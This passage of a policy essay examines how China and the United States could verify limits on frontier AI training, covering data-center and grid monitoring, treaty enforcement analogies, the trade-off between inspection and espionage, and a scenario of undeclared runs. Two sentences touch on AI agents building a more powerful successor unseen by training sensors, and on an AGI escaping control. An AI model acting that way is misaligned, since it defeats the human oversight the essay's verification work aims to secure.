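Two state-owned companies run most of China's electricity grid, so Beijing could gather the country's meter records fairly easily, whereas the United States has about 3,000 utilities, many of them privately owned. But Washington would have less reason to trust records from companies that Beijing controls. China also has more heavy industry, so a cheater there could probably hide among more large electricity users than Parshall counted in the United States.

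A small number of American companies own most of the largest data centers in the United States, so Chinese inspectors could cover much of the country's computing power by visiting relatively few sites. American inspectors in China would have to deal with technology companies, telecom operators and local governments. In either country, inspectors would learn very little about undeclared sites by visiting declared ones.

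For now, each government could expect to find an undisguised project as large as a leading developer's, but could not be confident of finding a few thousand chips that the other government was trying to hide.

### What monitoring would still miss

None of these methods measures progress in algorithms. A researcher may think of a better way to train models without using a computer, and can test it in experiments too small for anyone to notice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help states check limits on research, some by finding secret projects and others by monitoring known laboratories. But states would have to monitor people and ideas as well as machines. A state could also comply with every limit on training while its researchers found ways to make the next run much cheaper.

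Small runs are a related problem, because the rule in this example permits any run below 10²⁶ FLOP, however capable the resulting model. Lowering the limit would help only if inspectors could find the smaller clusters, and the table of visits shows how quickly the inspectors' work would grow.

Monitoring training would also miss harmful uses of models that already exist. Running a finished model takes only a small cluster. Even in a fully monitored data center, thousands of AI agents designing a more powerful successor would look like ordinary use on sensors meant to detect training.

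## How one state could check that another enforces its rules

Foreign inspectors could not visit every small computing cluster in China or the United States, but a few dozen could examine the national agency whose job is to find violators. They would want to read its rules, see how it searches, and study cases in which it stopped violators, preferably powerful ones.

Enforcement cases may be scarce. Few organizations can carry out the largest training runs, so an honest AI regulator could go for years without a case to show a rival state. An agency that has caught nobody may have deterred every would-be violator, or it may never have looked. Tax authorities don't have this problem, because among millions of taxpayers some always cheat.

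### Four ways to inspect an enforcer

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to adopt the measures it needs to carry out the treaty at home, set up a national authority and report what it has done. Staff at the OPCW, the organization that administers the convention, look for seven basic measures, including penalties for violators and criminal law that applies abroad. By July 2025, 166 of the 193 members had reported passing a law, and 130, including China and the United States, had covered all seven measures, according to the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025).

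The members supply this information themselves. If a country doesn't reply, its old entry generally stands, so Kiribati and Niue still count as fully covered based on updates from 2010. Russia is also among the 130 counted as having all the right laws, although Britain blames Russian military intelligence for a 2018 attack in Salisbury with a banned nerve agent. The convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member is known to have done so.

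Nuclear safeguards examine more of the enforcer's work. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that countries with safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty must keep a national system of accounting for nuclear material. Advisers who met in Tokyo in 1973 described this system as a defense against "operators, individuals or groups" who might divert material inside the country, according to the IAEA. The agency's own inspectors check whether the government itself is diverting any. How well the national system works also affects how the IAEA applies its safeguards in that country. An AI agreement would likewise need each state to monitor its own developers while outsiders monitor the state.

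China's civil nuclear sector shows how much outside inspection a great power will accept. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as a nuclear-weapon state, China doesn't have to put all its civilian plants under safeguards. It gives the IAEA a list of plants, the agency chooses which to inspect, and China may remove a plant from the list. The United States has a similar arrangement. Both countries have also invited foreign experts to review their nuclear safety regulators, the United States in 2010 and 2014 and China in 2010 and 2016. But China stopped publishing annual figures for its civilian plutonium after reporting the stock it held at the end of 2016. It has been more open about preventing accidents than about material that could also be used in bombs, and AGI would raise concerns about both accidents and weapons.

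The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, assesses both a country's laws and whether its enforcement works. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how FATF scores each country on 11 practical outcomes and lists those with weak controls. Reviewers from other countries look at investigations, convictions and confiscated money, so a country with excellent laws can still score badly.

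Foreign reviewers can help push a great power to pass a law, but they can't make it apply that law. FATF gave both the United States, in 2016, and China, in 2019, its lowest effectiveness rating for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, a weakness that an AI developer could exploit by renting chips through a shell company. Partly in response to such criticism, Congress passed a law in 2021 that made companies report their real owners, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

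Aviation audits have more force because a country can keep foreign planes out. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration also assesses foreign governments' oversight and can bar all of a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues note that China accepts foreign flight crews' licenses only if they meet ICAO standards.

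China has also acted when it doubted an American regulator's judgment. On March 11, 2019, the day after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, Chinese officials grounded the model, two days before the United States did. They didn't need American agreement, because keeping the planes on the ground in China was enough to protect passengers there. A ban at home would not protect either country from an AGI that escaped control in the other.

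### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would apply the aviation model to AI. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, and the system would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards. For example, a country might have to license the development of any model above 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train such models, and data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
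2. Each government licenses and inspects its own developers.
3. The organization certifies countries that have adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them chips.

As a condition of certification, the organization could require countries to write these trade restrictions into their own laws. Governments usually have to muster the political will to punish a treaty violator. The restrictions would then apply by default, and a government that wanted to spare the violator would have to change its law.

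The plan would also keep most foreign inspectors out of the leading laboratories, where they could learn valuable secrets. But outsiders would have to trust the local regulator more if they saw less themselves. Trager and colleagues recall that Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its work to elevator inspection. People would trust an elevator less if the sign inside said the building's owner had inspected it.

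In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) relies more heavily on controlling chips. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Developers would first have to notify their government of large training runs, and later provide a risk assessment or even obtain approval. Data centers would file usage reports so that auditors could find undeclared runs, which the government should halt.

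Such penalties could work well against Malaysia, which hosts many data centers but depends on foreign chips. They would be much weaker against China or the United States. Nobody is well placed to withhold chips from the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones, and the US government already withholds the best ones from China.

Import bans between the two countries would also change little, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. American developers would lose far more if Europe, Japan and India shut them out too, but those countries would have to give up tools that their own companies use every day. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over civil aviation or nuclear power, and that the stricter version of their plan might fail if a few large markets left.

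China and the United States would therefore have to deter each other mainly by threatening to end their own restraint. Certification could still give each evidence about the other, if both trusted the certifier. Belfield's wider plan would make that difficult, because it includes a US-led project to build frontier AI with allies. Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept chip rules tied to a project that excluded China.

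Trager and colleagues also leave out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. They expect agreement on military AI to take longer and hope that civilian rules will provide practice for it. Until then, a government could hold a valid certificate while its military trained a prohibited model.

### Why assurance and espionage come together

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must reveal enough to show whether a state is cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a large military advantage. States do not reach a deal when no form of monitoring can do both.

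A simplified version of their mathematical condition for a deal is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The right side is what a state expects to gain by arming secretly for a short period. It spends k for a chance λ of success, which is worth G. The left side is what it expects to lose, which is the reward for keeping the deal (S) multiplied by the chance that the other side learns of the cheating, either by detecting the attempt (with probability τ) or because the attempt succeeds.

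With λ = 0.1, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 20, the monitoring state must detect at least a third of attempts. If its inspectors also learned military secrets that made a conflict more profitable for that state, it would want a larger share of the deal's benefits to keep the peace, leaving less to reward the other side. If S fell from 20 to 8, only certain detection would be enough. Inspections that raised the chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent could therefore make a deal harder to reach.

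After the Gulf War, the United States wanted inspectors to search Saddam Hussein's palaces for banned weapons while it was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The inspections would have revealed how his guards protected him. According to Coe and Vaynman, he obstructed them for that reason, not because he had weapons to hide, but American leaders took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

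A government that lets a rival review its AI enforcement could face a similar danger. Case files might reveal where the best laboratories are, how they protect their models, and which training runs inspectors can't detect. They could also show that the regulator is weak. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its armed forces partly because they would expose what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard."

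### Three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about inspections for a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. In August 1960 Moscow offered three visits a year and Washington suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Moscow withdrew its offer the next year, saying the West wanted to send "NATO spies."

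In December 1962 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy to accept what he thought was an American offer of two to four inspections. The US negotiator, Arthur Dean, said he had mentioned eight to ten. Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter, according to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, while the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

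The two sides never closed that gap. In July Khrushchev refused all inspections. The treaty they signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which countries could monitor without visiting each other. Underground testing, which inspectors would have checked, remained legal.

Neither government could have determined scientifically whether three inspections or seven were enough. More inspections would have caught more cheating, but political leaders had to decide how much undetected cheating they could tolerate and how much spying they would risk. Governments negotiating an AI agreement would face the same decision about how many data centers a rival may visit or how many case files it may read.

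### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley thinks AI could turn this trade-off into a vicious circle. A monitored state fears what a rival could learn from its data and shares less, so the rival becomes less certain that the state is complying. The rival may use AI to get more out of the data it has, but the same analysis can also uncover more secrets. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which makes the monitored state even more afraid of spying.

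Even a record of which chips were busy could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centers are. A rival could combine that record with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers. The rival could also keep the data and reanalyze it in five years with better AI, so a cautious government has to consider what future systems might find.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability," which means designing a monitoring system to show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He also wants a jointly trusted panel to test claims about cheating and publish its conclusions and uncertainty without explaining how to cheat. Opponents of a nuclear test ban could point out that a large underground cavity would muffle an explosion. The idea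 was sound, but nobody knew how practical it would be, and politicians could choose the assumptions that suited them.

Finally, Daley wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades on methods that later became part of the 1996 test-ban treaty's verification system. He thinks AI work would need much shorter cycles and might start with unofficial exercises or separate national ones.

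He doesn't measure how strong the vicious circle would be, and the Cold War is evidence that it isn't inevitable. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites made the first limits on strategic missiles possible because each side could count the other's silos without going there. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting missile sites "anytime, anywhere," then realized that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. Negotiators instead agreed on a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. That helped produce the 1987 treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles.

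These successes suggest that monitoring makes agreement easier when it is limited to a narrow question. A reviewer of AI enforcement could likewise check when a regulator discovered a run, when it issued an order and when the chips stopped, without asking how the model worked.

### Two undeclared runs

Suppose China and the United States have promised that their developers will declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither has changed its laws. On the same day, a Chinese firm and an American firm each begin an undeclared run on 20,000 rented H100s. Each run will take about 145 days, and neither firm plans to release its model. After 30 days, a worried engineer at each firm decides to tell someone.

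Nobody in China outside the firm has had much reason to notice. The electricity company supplies about 28 megawatts to a building it knows is a data center. City officials are pleased with the investment. The CAC has received no filing because the firm offers nothing to the public.

The engineer has no obvious office to call, since no Chinese agency is clearly responsible for judging frontier models. A city official might suppress the report. But if the report reached the party leadership by day 60, the firm would probably stop within days.

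Washington might not learn that Beijing had stopped the run, because the chips would go to another customer and there might be no published order or court case. Beijing could tell Washington through the planned incident channel, but the two governments haven't said publicly what they would report through it. If American spies had learned on day 50 that the run was under way, Washington could still believe that Beijing was letting it continue.

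In the United States, the cloud company knows who is renting the chips, but it has no general duty to tell the federal government about an American customer's training run. The firm has had no such duty either since President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order. If the firm's annual revenue is below $500 million, the strictest parts of California's law don't apply to it. The engineer could go to California's attorney general, CAISI or a newspaper.

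Washington could therefore know about the run by day 31 and still fail to stop it. CAISI could ask to test the model, but the firm could refuse. The Commerce Department could try to keep foreign employees away from the model, but American employees could continue the work. If the president used emergency powers on day 60, the firm would sue. A judge might suspend the order during the case, and the run would finish 85 days later.

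China could follow much of this in court documents and the press. It would have good evidence that the US government had found the run but couldn't stop it. Some Chinese officials might suspect that the US government had wanted to lose.

In this example, China is weakest at discovering the run and proving that it stopped, so it would need an office that receives warnings from employees and keeps records that foreign reviewers can see. The United States is weakest at issuing an order that stays in force, and would need a statute that lets officials pause a run while a court considers the case. If both countries required data centers to report large jobs, as Belfield proposes, neither government would have to wait for an employee's warning.

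### First steps and what they would prove

The two governments could start with measures that require little access to each other's laboratories.

| Step | What the rival would see | What it would prove | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Messages about runs that the other government found or stopped | The government will sometimes admit a problem | Whether it reports the most serious cases |
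| Shared test methods | The tests and some results | Testers in both countries can recognize the same dangers | Whether anyone acts on a bad result |
| Joint trials | How well inspectors find harmless practice runs | Inspectors can find runs of that kind | Whether they would search for a run their government wanted |
| Full regime | Permits, case files, monitoring data and site visits | The state regularly finds and stops private violators | Very small runs and secret state projects |

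An incident notice is the best evidence of a state's honesty when its rival already knows about the incident. If Washington had secretly learned of a Chinese training run and Beijing then reported it unprompted, American officials would have reason to believe Beijing's next report. The notices would need precise written definitions, as the confusion over Dean's offer shows.

Shared tests are probably the easiest step, because each government wants good tests for its own use. They would show that a regulator could judge a model's danger, but not that the regulator would act on that judgment.

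In a joint trial, a team trusted by both countries could start harmless training runs at secret locations and see whether the local regulator found them in time. This would produce evidence even in a country with no real violators. If inspectors found all 20 practice runs, the rival could be 95 percent confident that they would find at least 86 percent of similar ones. To show a rate of at least 93 percent with the same confidence, they would have to find 42 in a row. Officials would have to keep the locations from the inspectors, and a government trying to impress its rival could search harder during the trial than it normally would.

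These steps may not lead naturally to a full regime. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that rivals often reach agreements when political change, such as a new leader, makes the future uncertain. Rivals that have relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while rivals that expect deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. China and the United States are closer to the second group, so they might do little for years and then negotiate strict inspections all at once. Joint trials would still be useful preparation, because negotiators would know which methods worked.

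Some modest agreements could also be harder to verify than they appear. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge about AI risks, within political limits, but not yet one to detect and respond to computing emergencies. They say only "maybe" to whether five years of serious work could make the second kind verifiable. A promise to report and stop dangerous runs may be similarly hard to verify.

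A full regime would combine a law against undeclared training runs, monitoring of large data centers, reviews of the regulator's cases and an agreed response to violations. It would give each government fairly strong evidence about the other's private developers. A foreign reviewer would need to see the regulator inspect a military data center, or at least receive limited data from a sensor there, to learn whether the rules also applied to the army. Neither country now has an AI regulator with the power to enter a military data center.
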